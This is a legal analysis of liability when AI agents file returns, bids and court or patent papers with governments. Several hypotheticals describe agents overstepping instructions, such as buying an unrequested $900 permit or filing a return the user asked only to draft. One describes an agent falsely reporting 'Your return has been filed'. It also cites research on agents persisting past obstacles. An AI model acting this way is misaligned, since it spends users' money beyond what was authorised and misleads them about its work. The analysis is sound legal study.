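Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error and say that she didn't intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return whatever she received, and she can't have benefited from it. The other side can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

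So if she means to order 100 light fittings but types 1,000, and the shop's website takes the order without a confirmation page, she can probably undo it. If her AI agent types 1,000, she can't use this rule, because the commissioners limited it to errors made by individuals. They called a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error". A separate rule covers system errors if both sides had agreed to use a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it. Otherwise, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake apply, and the law of mistake is harder to use.

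| Who makes the error | Who receives it | Does section 10's protection for individuals apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | The other side's electronic agent | Yes, if she had no chance to correct it |
| The individual | A human being | No |
| Her AI agent | The other side's electronic agent | No |
| Her AI agent | A human being | No |

The distinction made sense in 1999. The commissioners wanted businesses that used machines to build in safeguards for the people who dealt with them, and they assumed that those people wouldn't be using machines themselves. An individual may now use one too, but she didn't build it and can't add safeguards to it. The electrician also can't negotiate a procedure for catching errors with a website's operator, as two large companies can when their computers trade with each other.

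Confirmation pages make her position odder. A page that displays the order with the question "Is this correct?" defeats a claim under section 10, because it gives the individual an opportunity to fix the error. When an AI agent is using the website, the page is shown to the agent, which may click straight through. If her own assistant asks her to confirm the order, she gets a chance to catch the error. She could then argue that approving the wrong number was her own mistake, and that the website never gave her a chance to correct it. A court may be reluctant, though, to treat the agent's error as hers for this purpose.

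Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law would narrow the gap where a legislature enacts it. It applies whether the other side is a person or a machine, and it covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but still do something unexpected. The other party can't rely on the action if two conditions are both met:

- The party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it.
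- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose the cleaning company's agent bids £9,000 for a job that normally costs £90,000. The council's portal might accept the bid before any official sees it, so nobody at the council knows about the error. The second condition can still be met, because a reasonable council would have noticed. If the agent instead bids £84,000 because it left out the cost of window cleaning, the council has no reason to suspect an error, and the company is bound by that price.

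The first condition is harder to apply to AI. In the tax tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 with web search got a third of returns wrong. Someone who uses such a system could reasonably expect some mistakes, and the other side might argue that this rules out article 8. But the article would then rarely apply, since UNCITRAL aimed it mainly at AI systems, which are known to be unpredictable. A more sensible test is whether the user could have expected the particular action, such as a bid at a tenth of the normal price, although the text doesn't specify which test applies.

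Article 8 is optional, and the parties can agree to exclude it. Some people who worked on the Model Law thought that existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them. A special rule could also let a party escape a contract made by software when it could not escape the same contract made by people. These concerns are reasonable, but they are more persuasive for companies with legal departments than for a citizen whose AI assistant made an error.

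### Do these rules reach the state?

UETA applies to a "transaction", which it defines as something that happens between two or more persons and relates to "business, commercial, or governmental affairs". A "person" can be a government agency, so a return sent to a state's tax department seems to fit. The commissioners excluded purely one-sided acts, such as making a will, but a return goes to a department that will act on it.

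UETA applies only to parties that have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement. An agency that runs an online filing portal has surely agreed to receive electronic forms, but its agreement to receive them from software is less certain, especially if the portal's terms ban automated access. UETA requires agreement only to the use of electronic means, so the agency's consent to electronic forms is probably enough, though the agency could argue otherwise.

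Sections 17 to 19 deal with government, and states can leave them out. Section 17 concerns whether agencies will create and keep electronic records, section 18 concerns whether they will accept them from the public, and section 19 encourages agencies to use compatible systems. Texas.Public.Law's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* shows that Texas, for example, has a section on accepting and distributing electronic records. A state that leaves out all three still has sections 1 to 16, which apply to public bodies that take part in transactions.

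None of the three contains a rule on whose act a filing is, but section 18 lets an agency set criteria for "any third party used by a person filing a document". A state tax department could perhaps use this power to require the companies behind AI agents to register, or to keep records of what their agents did.

UETA's main rules apply unevenly to a state tax return. Section 9 covers any electronic record, so it can make the return the electrician's act. Section 14 doesn't help, because it concerns contracts. Section 10 might protect her if she mistyped a figure into a state portal that had no review page, since the portal is the state's electronic agent, but that would stretch a rule written for shopping. It wouldn't cover an error by her AI agent. UETA also doesn't govern the bank transfer when an agent pays a road charge, because it excludes transactions governed by the commercial code's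 rules on cheques and funds transfers.

E-SIGN is narrower. The U.S. Code defines its transactions as those concerning "business, consumer, or commercial affairs". The *Guidance on Implementing the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* from OMB, the White House budget office, records that earlier versions of the bill included "governmental transactions" and that Congress specifically rejected the term. OMB gives census reporting as an example of what the definition excludes. The guidance isn't binding, but a court would find this history difficult to ignore.

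Whether E-SIGN applies depends on what the government is doing. When an agency buys cleaning services, it is acting commercially and E-SIGN applies. OMB also considers government-backed mortgages covered. For ordinary filings, the Government Paperwork Elimination Act separately requires federal agencies to accept electronic forms and signatures where practicable, but that requirement doesn't establish who is responsible when software fills in the form.

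| What the agent sends | UETA | E-SIGN |
|---|---|---|
| A bid to a state or city | Yes, if the public body deals electronically | Yes, but UETA usually displaces it |
| A return or claim to a state agency | Probably | Probably not |
| A bid to a federal agency | Probably not | Yes |
| A return or claim to a federal agency | Probably not | Probably not |

*Likely reach of the two US statutes in a state that has adopted UETA.*

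The entries for UETA are "probably not" because it is state law, and federal law governs dealings with federal agencies. E-SIGN's rule on electronic agents covers any "contract or other record", which would suit a tax return much better than UETA's section 14 does, but E-SIGN mostly doesn't apply to tax returns. An American who uses an AI agent to file a federal return therefore gets little help from either statute and has to look to tax law instead.

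The Model Law on Automated Contracting applies only to forming and performing contracts. It doesn't exclude contracts with public bodies, so it could cover the cleaning company's bid, but it wouldn't cover the electrician's return or a claim for unemployment benefit. UNCITRAL suggests that states might use the law's concepts outside contracts.

A legislature could easily borrow Article 7 by providing that a return filed by software belongs to the person who used the software, even if its contents surprise her. Borrowing Article 8 would be a bigger step because it would affect what the authority could rely on. If the electrician's bank had already reported an income of 4,100, the authority could reasonably be expected to know that 41,000 was a mistake, and it might lose the right to treat the higher figure as hers.

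## Does it matter that the agent exceeded its instructions?

If the cleaning company's agent bids for the town hall as well as the schools, E-SIGN and UETA leave it to other law whether the town hall bid counts as the company's. If an employee had sent the bid, a court would apply the law of agency, which has rules for people who exceed their authority. Several of those rules depend on the agent's beliefs, duties or money, and software legally has none of these. A user who gave an AI agent clear limits may therefore still be responsible to the government for what it did beyond them, unless the government could see the limits. The instructions are likely to matter more in dividing responsibility between the user and the deployer.

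### When a human agent goes too far

Suppose the cleaning company hires a bid manager and tells her to bid only for jobs worth less than $50,000, but she offers to clean a hospital for $200,000. The standard summary of the US rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which American courts often follow, although it isn't legislation.

Under the Restatement, the manager has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the company has said or done, that it wants her to make the bid. She knows about the limit, so she has no actual authority to bid on the hospital. If the company had only told her to win as much work as she could, she might have had that authority.

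Apparent authority depends on what the other side believes. If an employee makes a bid to a hospital that she wasn't authorized to make, the hospital can hold her company to it if it reasonably thought she was allowed to make it. That belief must come from something the company did, such as giving her the title "head of contracts", and not from her own assurances.

DeMott uses two cases to show how this works in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. In the more recent one, a man bought scrap railcars with a cheque for about $116,000 that bounced. He had written from an email address at another company, Recovery Express, so the seller sued Recovery Express. A federal court rejected the claim in 2006 because an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, anyone with a company email address, even a night watchman, could sign the same contracts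 as the president.

In a 1917 case, Thomas Edison's record company had told its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue, but the agent hired them on ordinary terms. The court held the company liable because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. A private limit on an agent's authority may therefore give the principal little protection.

The company can also adopt the bid afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a principal that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as if it had authorised the act.

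A separate rule covers harm to others. An employer is liable for wrongs, such as negligence, that an employee commits in the course of the job. It isn't liable if she was on what lawyers call a "frolic", meaning business of her own that had nothing to do with serving the employer. Breaking an instruction doesn't by itself make something a frolic.

If the hospital holds the company to the bid, the company can try to recover its loss from the manager, because an agent has a duty to stay within her authority and obey lawful instructions.

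### Which of these rules work for software

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, concludes that a computer program is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. It can't be a principal or an agent, because it isn't a person with rights and obligations. If it malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty machine. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic. DeMott was writing about programs that act within constraints set in advance, but an AI agent that finds its own way around a restriction still isn't a person.

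Actual authority is the hardest rule to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A court could instead ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same instructions, which seems workable but would be a new rule.

Apparent authority depends on what the other side believes, so it doesn't matter that software has no beliefs. But the doctrine is hard to apply when the agent works in the electrician's own browser session, because the tax authority then believes that she is filing the return herself, not that someone is filing it with her permission.

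The Restatement's rule on estoppel fits this better. Someone who carelessly leads others to believe that a transaction is on her account can be liable to them if they justifiably act on that belief to their detriment. Leaving an agent alone in a logged-in account might count as careless. A token that records what the agent may do would fit apparent authority better, because the user would have told the government body something about the agent's powers.

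Ratification applies to AI agents almost unchanged, since it depends on what the user does after she learns of the act. But a user who never opens her receipts may not learn of it.

The frolic rule would rarely help the user even if courts did apply it to software. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) had an AI agent build a small server with a login system while they sabotaged the work with missing files, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent tried many other approaches and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is weak evidence because it covers only one coding task and an AI system designed and ran most of the experiment. Still, the result is consistent with the "persistence" that Anthropic blamed for its incidents. An agent that breaks a rule to finish the user's task resembles an overzealous employee, and employers are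 generally liable for what such employees do.

Stern and Greenwood think a customer could argue that the deployer is her legal agent, in which case agency law would also apply. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. If the deployer were the electrician's agent in this sense, the software would be the deployer's tool, and the deployer could have breached its duty to her when the software exceeded her instructions. That would help her recover her loss, but she might still be bound by the return.

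### Whose instructions did it exceed?

A human agent owes the principal loyalty. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) lists loyalty among the old agency problems that AI agents revive, along with authority, delegation and the agent knowing more than the principal. A principal can't watch everything an agent does without losing the benefit of having one. Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software whose decisions can't be interpreted and are made too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow.

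Loyalty is also a bigger problem with AI agents than with most human agents, because several parties instruct the software at once. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists these parties as the developer, the company that hosts the model, the deployer and the user. Developers' instructions override the user's on safety, so the agent can't give the user the undivided loyalty expected under agency law.

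Some of this is good for the government, because an agent loyal only to its user would carry out illegal orders, such as an order to invent a tax deduction. But a deployer can also use its standing instructions to make money. Suppose it earns a commission on paid extras and tells the assistant to add them whenever a government website offers them. The assistant then exceeds the electrician's instructions because it is following the deployer's.

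A court that looked only at the user's prompt would wrongly conclude that nobody was controlling the agent, when someone else was. Under the Restatement, a human agent who took a secret commission from a third party would breach a duty to the principal. The deployer could owe the user the same duty if it is her legal agent, although *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies can narrow such duties in their terms of service.

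### Two chatbots that said too much

There is little case law on agents that users send to government systems. The closest decisions concern companies whose chatbots told customers things the companies hadn't approved.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Under the airline's actual policy, which was on a page the chatbot linked to, customers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused.

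In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for it as for the rest of the site.

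The tribunal based liability on negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed by. It did not hold that the chatbot's offer was a contract, although the damages equaled the discount Moffatt would have received if the offer had been real.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is weak authority. In an email to fellow private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Air Canada also presented its case badly, relying on contract terms it never produced and giving no information about how the chatbot worked.

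In June 2025, a man in China surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that didn't exist and repeated the claim when he objected. It wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

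The court ruled in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The judgment itself was not public when they wrote, but a Chinese newspaper report, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- The AI was not a legal person, so it couldn't be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
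- The company had not used the AI as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Ordinary expectations and business practice gave Liang no reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the AI wrote.

Liang's claim for being misled also failed. The court found no fault because the company had displayed warnings that answers might be wrong and had used standard methods to improve accuracy. Liang also had no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false information hadn't materially affected his choice of university.

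Both decisions rest on the idea that a chatbot isn't a person, but that idea helped the customer in one case and the company in the other. Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot because the chatbot had no legal existence of its own. In Hangzhou, the AI couldn't make a promise for the company for the same reason. The outcomes differ mostly because the customers asked for different things. Moffatt wanted compensation for a loss caused by false information, while Liang's boldest argument was that the AI had made a binding promise.

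The two cases would probably have come out differently even under one country's law, because their facts differed. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, and a customer could reasonably expect it to know them. Liang's app answered questions about anything, and nobody would expect it to have power over its operator's bank account. Moffatt had also spent money before discovering the mistake, while Liang was already arguing with the app about its error when it made the promise.

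The Hangzhou court's reasoning therefore doesn't let a company disown everything its AI sends. A business that sets up an AI to accept orders is using it to communicate its intentions, which the court said the company in its case had not done. The electrician is closer to the business that accepts orders, because she set up her assistant to send a return, and a tax authority has good reason to rely on a completed return that arrives through her account. She would have a better argument for disowning the message if the assistant had used the portal's help chat to offer the authority a donation.

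### Who should bear the risk?

DeMott takes the tool view, under which the user is responsible for everything the software does. Its great advantage is certainty. A tax authority that handles millions of returns can't investigate what each taxpayer typed to an assistant, and taxpayers who regretted a return would be tempted to claim that the assistant had exceeded its instructions. Under UNCITRAL's Model Law, users similarly can't escape responsibility solely because an outcome was unexpected. But an AI agent, unlike a fax machine, can decide what to send. The tool view doesn't encourage users to take care, because a user who sets careful limits is just as responsible as one who sets none.

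On the agency-law view, the limits a user sets on an agent matter. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that commands, settings and permission toggles could prove what a user authorised, and that repeatedly letting an agent do something could imply permission to do it again. This approach favours users who set limits and government agencies that check them, but it leaves room for argument about what a vague instruction implied. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that computer scientists and lawyers have long recognised the problem of incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the third parties who deal with an agent. When an agent deals with a government system, the third party is a government office that has not seen the user's instructions.

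Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed a more radical change in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of its subject. They would treat sophisticated programs as legal agents and were open to making them legal persons. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against the idea, confirms that they rely on a comparison with companies, which also have no minds but are already legal persons. Their proposal is meant more to protect the people who use and deal with programs than to give programs rights.

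A society can also grant legal personality in part. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), several of whom are researchers at Google DeepMind, see it as a bundle of separable rights and responsibilities. An AI that makes contracts could be given only the parts needed to make it subject to sanctions.

The practical objection to sanctioning an AI agent is that the sanction achieves nothing unless someone has provided funds or insurance to cover it, and the law could simply require the deployer to do that. Companies might also shift their debts onto an agent that has its own legal identity. Gervais and Nay add that an AI system is hard to punish because it can change into a "different" person.

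In their 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin focus on the danger AI poses rather than on what it is. They describe AI programs as things that create risks but have no intentions. The law can deal with such things by ascribing an intention to them or by applying an objective standard, usually reasonable conduct. The objective standard is attractive because a court can compare the agent's behaviour with that of a careful person without establishing any intention, and then look for the human or company that should have prevented the mistake.

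Asking whether the agent was careless works best in cases about harm. It is less useful for deciding whether a filing is valid, because a careless purchase can still be binding. A court would also need to decide what to compare the agent with. An AI assistant that makes mistakes on tax returns may seem careless compared with an accountant but not compared with competing assistants.

Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for assuming that AI can't have intentions, since courts have always inferred intent from behaviour and imputed it to companies. Ayres and Balkin also accept that the law can ascribe intent, which narrows the disagreement. Gervais and Nay propose attribution without personhood, in which a court may treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, but a human or a company always bears the consequences. They suggest considering how independently the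 system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was.

One proposal for contracts is to ask whether the principal had outwardly authorised the *type* of transaction. Under this rule, someone who delegates broadly bears the risk that the agent does something unexpected. Its proponents argue that autonomy strengthens the rule, because principals often understand the systems they deploy better than the other party does. That is persuasive when an airline deploys a chatbot, but much less so when an electrician uses a subscription assistant to deal with a national tax authority.

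They also leave open how a court should divide responsibility among the user, the deployer and the developer, but their approach stops all three from blaming the machine. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that California has adopted a narrow version of that idea.

### The licence and the permit

Suppose the electrician works in an American city and tells her assistant, "Renew my licence." The renewal costs $80. The city's portal also sells a $900 permit for work on large commercial buildings. The assistant has read a customer's email that mentions an office block, so it buys the permit as well. The portal charges the card saved in her account. Leaving aside the law of mistake and the city's refund rules, can she get the $900 back?

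The tool view treats an AI assistant as its user's tool, so the user is responsible for a purchase it makes from her account, even if she asked only for a renewal. She can complain to the deployer.

Under agency law she has a better chance. Nothing in "renew my licence" suggests a second permit, so the assistant had no actual authority to buy one. The result then depends on how it got into her account:

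- If she gave it a token that covered only renewals, the city could see the limit and should have refused the purchase.
- If the token covered every transaction, the city could reasonably assume that she had approved the permit. Her private instruction would help her no more than Edison's secret limit helped his company.
- If the assistant worked in her own session, the city thought it was dealing with her. It could rely on estoppel if she had been careless, but only if the sale had cost it something. Cancelling an automatic permit costs almost nothing, unless the city had a fixed number and had turned someone else away.

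She would lose this argument if she found the permit, kept quiet and used it to take the job in the office block, because she would then have ratified what the agent did.

If the assistant had legal personality, the purchase didn't bind the electrician and the city had suffered a loss, the city could also claim against the assistant, or in practice against any fund or insurance behind it. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would look for someone who had been careless. A deployer that let its assistant spend $900 without asking would be an obvious candidate, and a user who had switched off the confirmation prompt might be another. The result under Gervais and Nay's test would depend on how broadly a court defined the type of transaction. The permit falls outside "renewing a licence" but might fall within "dealing with the city's licensing office".

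Now suppose she had typed, "Keep my paperwork in order."

| View | "Renew my licence" | "Keep my paperwork in order" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | She bears the $900 | She bears the $900 |
| Agency law | She may get it back, depending on what the city could see | She probably bears it |
| Legal personality | As under agency law, but the city could also claim against the AI | She probably bears it |
| Objective standards | Whoever was careless bears it, probably the deployer | The same, but her vagueness counts against her |
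| Attribution without personhood | A person or company bears it, perhaps the deployer | She probably bears it |

*Likely outcomes for the $900 permit, before any rule on mistakes or refunds.*

The choice of theory matters most when the instruction was narrow. The agency-law result then seems the fairest, because it gives the user a reason to set limits and the city a reason to check them, but it requires a portal that can read those limits. Most governments offer only an ordinary website, where the city sees just the electrician's login, and a court would probably start by treating the agent as a tool.

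## Who answers for a form that an AI agent submits?

Governments usually require a particular person to sign a form, or to send it from an account in that person's name, rather than rely on agency law alone to establish who is behind it. This gives them somebody to question later. In slides from 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) pointed out that lawyers can make the person who signed a paper testify about its contents.

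An AI agent can type a person's name or tick a declaration, but whether that counts as the person's signature depends on the office that receives the form. The American rules for federal tax, federal courts and patents differ quite a lot.

### Signing an American tax return

U.S. federal law requires taxpayers to sign their returns under penalties of perjury. Treasury regulations let an agent sign for an individual who is ill or injured, has been abroad for at least the 60 days before the deadline, or has special permission from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If the electrician were American, being busy wouldn't normally allow her to leave the signing to a bookkeeper, let alone to software.

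A taxpayer can let someone else enter her signature, though, and she is still the one who has signed. Before a paid preparer files electronically, the taxpayer checks the finished return and signs Form 8879. She declares on the form that the return is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of her knowledge and belief, and authorises the preparer to enter her signature and send the return.

People who file with consumer software don't need Form 8879. They choose a five-digit PIN and prove who they are with a figure from last year's return or last year's PIN. An agent that can search the electrician's email may well find last year's return there, which would give it everything it needs to sign as her. But the declaration covers her own knowledge and belief, and if she never opened the return, she has no belief about most of its figures.

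### Late returns

Robert Boyle was the executor of his mother's estate and hired a lawyer to file its tax return, which was due on 14 June 1979. Boyle handed over the records and called several times to ask about progress. The lawyer left the deadline off the office calendar and filed the return three months late. The IRS charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45.

US law excuses a late tax return if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause". In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court held that relying on an agent to file is not reasonable cause. The duty to file on time belongs to the taxpayer, and it takes no expertise to find out a deadline and make sure someone meets it. The court wanted a clear rule because the government can't weigh each excuse separately when it monitors millions of taxpayers. Taxpayers may still be excused for causes largely outside their control, such as postal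 delays and illness.

Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, lost more than Boyle did, although he had been more careful. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, Lee reviewed the returns that his accountant had prepared and signed Form 8879 before each deadline. The accountant never sent them, apparently because the firm's software couldn't handle returns that complex. The IRS had the wrong address for Lee, so he found out only when one of its agents came to his office in December 2018. By then it was too late to apply a $288,409 overpayment from 2014 to his tax for the next two years. He owed that tax and more than $70,000 in penalties.

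A federal appeals court ruled against Lee in October 2023, in an opinion reprinted in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023). Signing Form 8879 had only authorised the accountant to file. An electronic return isn't filed until the IRS acknowledges accepting it, and Lee had never checked for that acknowledgement. He had already sued the accountant and settled, but that didn't change what he owed the IRS.

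One of the judges, Lagoa, agreed with the result but wrote separately to warn taxpayers. Lagoa thought it unclear whether a client would be excused even if the accountant lied about having filed. Procedurally Taxing's *Boyle Strikes Again* describes a similar case in another court. A lawyer assured a client in prison that his tax returns were being filed, but filed nothing and embezzled the client's money. The client still owed the penalties.

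These cases give someone whose AI agent misses a deadline very little chance of avoiding the penalty. If the electrician's agent gets stuck on a login page but tells her, "Your return has been filed," she is in much the same position as Lee. The penalty is 5 per cent of the tax due for each month or part of a month the return is late, up to 25 per cent, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), a watchdog inside the IRS. The court in Lee's case also cited *All Stacked Up Masonry v. United States*, a 2020 decision that relying on tax software doesn't excuse late filing.

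An outage at the AI company on the last evening might count as outside her control, but a court would probably ask why she hadn't filed the return herself.

The rule is harsh, but the electrician can easily protect herself by checking for the IRS's acknowledgement instead of trusting the agent's message. A 2019 ruling quoted by The Tax Adviser held that "it would never be reasonable to blindly take someone's word" on this, and that reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot's word too.

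### Wrong figures and the software defence

*Boyle* covers deadlines but not bad advice. The Supreme Court accepted that most taxpayers can't spot a mistake in an accountant's or lawyer's advice on tax law, and that making them get a second opinion would defeat the purpose of hiring an expert.

That distinction matters for the penalty on inaccurate returns, which is usually 20 per cent of the underpaid tax if the taxpayer was negligent or the shortfall was large. She can avoid it by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. (Deliberate falsehood is a different matter, which the next section takes up.)

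Taxpayers have often blamed their software for errors on their returns, mostly without success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court replied that "tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it." *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011) is a rare exception. Olsen made a single mistake while copying figures from an unfamiliar form into a tax program, and the court cancelled the penalty because he had honestly tried to get the return right. The court used a simplified procedure for small disputes, so the decision isn't a precedent.

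In both cases the taxpayer had typed in the data, but the electrician typed only one sentence, and her agent found the invoice and entered 41,000 by itself. A court would probably still expect her to check the result, at least for facts she knows, and to notice that she hadn't earned 41,000 from rewiring one kitchen.

Errors of law are harder. If the agent deducts the whole cost of the van, she might argue that she relied on it as other people rely on an accountant. The Tax Court accepts that argument if the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, the taxpayer supplied all the necessary information, and she relied on the advice in good faith. She might meet the last two conditions. The first is a problem, because software isn't a professional, and the strongest models that Han and colleagues tested got most returns wrong when they worked alone. An assistant that runs a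 well-tested tax program would give her a better case, but she would still be asking the court to treat a product as an adviser. (Whether the company behind it counts as a tax preparer matters more for recovering her loss.)

### Court papers

Federal courts let an account do the work of a signature. Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in December 2018, a filing counts as signed by a person if it meets these conditions:

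- It came through that person's electronic-filing account.
- The person authorised it.
- The person's name is in the signature block.

Under the rule, a paralegal can submit the filing for the person, and presumably an AI agent can too. People without a lawyer may file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it, so for now the rule mainly affects law firms.

The rule also doesn't specify how precise the authorisation must be. The official note, printed in *2018-2019 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Approved* (2018), only repeats the rule's wording on this point. A lawyer who tells an agent to "file a reply whenever they file a motion" has given some authorisation, but hasn't seen any of the replies.

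Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later argues for a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it has a proper purpose, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, and that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. The Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the lawyer who signs can't leave this check to anyone else, even a partner. A later amendment made law firms responsible too in most cases.

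Judges have applied these duties to citations that AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT and another signed it without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side questioned them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming judge fined the lawyer who had used an AI tool $3,000 and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their names were on the motion and they hadn't read it. Neither judge fined the company that made the tool.

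### Patent filings

The patent office is much stricter about the signature itself, which the named person must enter. A secretary may not type a lawyer's name even if the lawyer says to, and the USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) applies the same rule to AI. An agent may fill in the form and upload the documents, but the named person has to type the signature.

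| Where the document goes | Who may enter the signature | Is it signed if a person approves it and tells an AI agent to sign and send it? |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | The taxpayer, or a preparer she has authorised on Form 8879 | Unclear |
| Federal court | Anyone the account holder has authorised | Probably |
| Patent office | Only the person named | No |

*Signature rules in three US federal systems.*

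An AI system can't hold an account with the patent office either, and a patent lawyer can't sponsor it as support staff. The USPTO's *Patent Electronic System Subscriber Agreement* (2018) also forbids account holders from letting others use their login. A strict reading might stop a lawyer from lending the login to an agent, although the guidance clearly expects people to use AI tools to submit documents. A practical reading is that the lawyer may run the tool but must stay in charge of the session.

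Under the guidance, anyone who uses an AI tool to submit documents is also responsible for making sure that it doesn't exceed their authorised access, for example by filing papers in someone else's application. If it does, they can lose their account and may face civil or criminal action. The guidance makes no exception for users who told the tool not to exceed that access.

The patent office modelled the duty to check a filing's contents closely on Rule 11. Under its guidance, relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. Applicants must disclose to the office earlier inventions and publications that they know might affect their claim. An AI tool could easily collect hundreds, but the person who signs the list must have reviewed every item. This may limit a busy patent lawyer's use of agents more than the signature rule does.

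The guidance doesn't have the force of law, although the signature rules it explains do. The USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed it as current in April 2026. Its statement that a human must have contributed significantly to every claim in a patent is out of date, because it comes from a document on inventorship that the office withdrew in November 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), the office now regards AI as a tool similar to laboratory equipment. This change in how the office decides who counts as the inventor doesn't affect who has to sign.

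### Reasonable care in Britain

British tax law gives more weight to what the taxpayer did. Under Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007, a taxpayer whose return contains a careless error can owe a penalty of up to 30 per cent of the tax at stake, or more if the error was deliberate. An error is careless if she failed to take reasonable care. She also answers for careless errors in a return that someone else submits on her behalf, unless she satisfies the tax authority, HMRC, that she took reasonable care to avoid them.

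In *Hanson v. HMRC* (2012), a tribunal cancelled the penalty of a man whose accountant had wrongly claimed a tax relief for him. He had used the same accountant for years, and the point was too technical for him to check. An American court might well have reached the same result, since *Boyle* also allows people to rely on expert advice.

The Act has no separate rule for software. An AI agent isn't a person, so the defence for an agent's errors probably covers the electrician only if the deployer is legally her agent. This may not matter much, because HMRC can't penalise her for her own innocent errors either. In both cases she would have to explain what she did to avoid the mistake. Choosing a well-tested product, giving it complete records and reading the main figures before it filed would all help, but telling it to "claim whatever I can" and not checking the return would not.

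Her duty continues after the return is submitted. If she later discovers an innocent error and doesn't take reasonable steps to tell HMRC, the law treats the error as careless.

### A valid login and no permission

Now suppose the electrician asked only for a draft, but the agent entered her PIN, ticked the declaration and sent the return. Nobody stole her password, and the authority's system detected nothing unusual. The rules seem to have been written for a person who approves a filing or an impostor who breaks in, and this case fits neither. The nearest precedents involve people who signed for other people.

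The written rules for federal courts are fairly clear. A document counts as signed only if the lawyer authorised it. Under Rule 11, the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. The lawyer can disown the document and perhaps miss a deadline, or sign it and vouch for everything in it. Relying on the document at a hearing would also count as vouching for it.

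As with the $900 permit, much would depend on how broad the instruction was. "Draft a reply" doesn't authorize the agent to file it, but "handle the reply" probably does. The lawyer would also have to explain why an agent had unrestricted access to the account.

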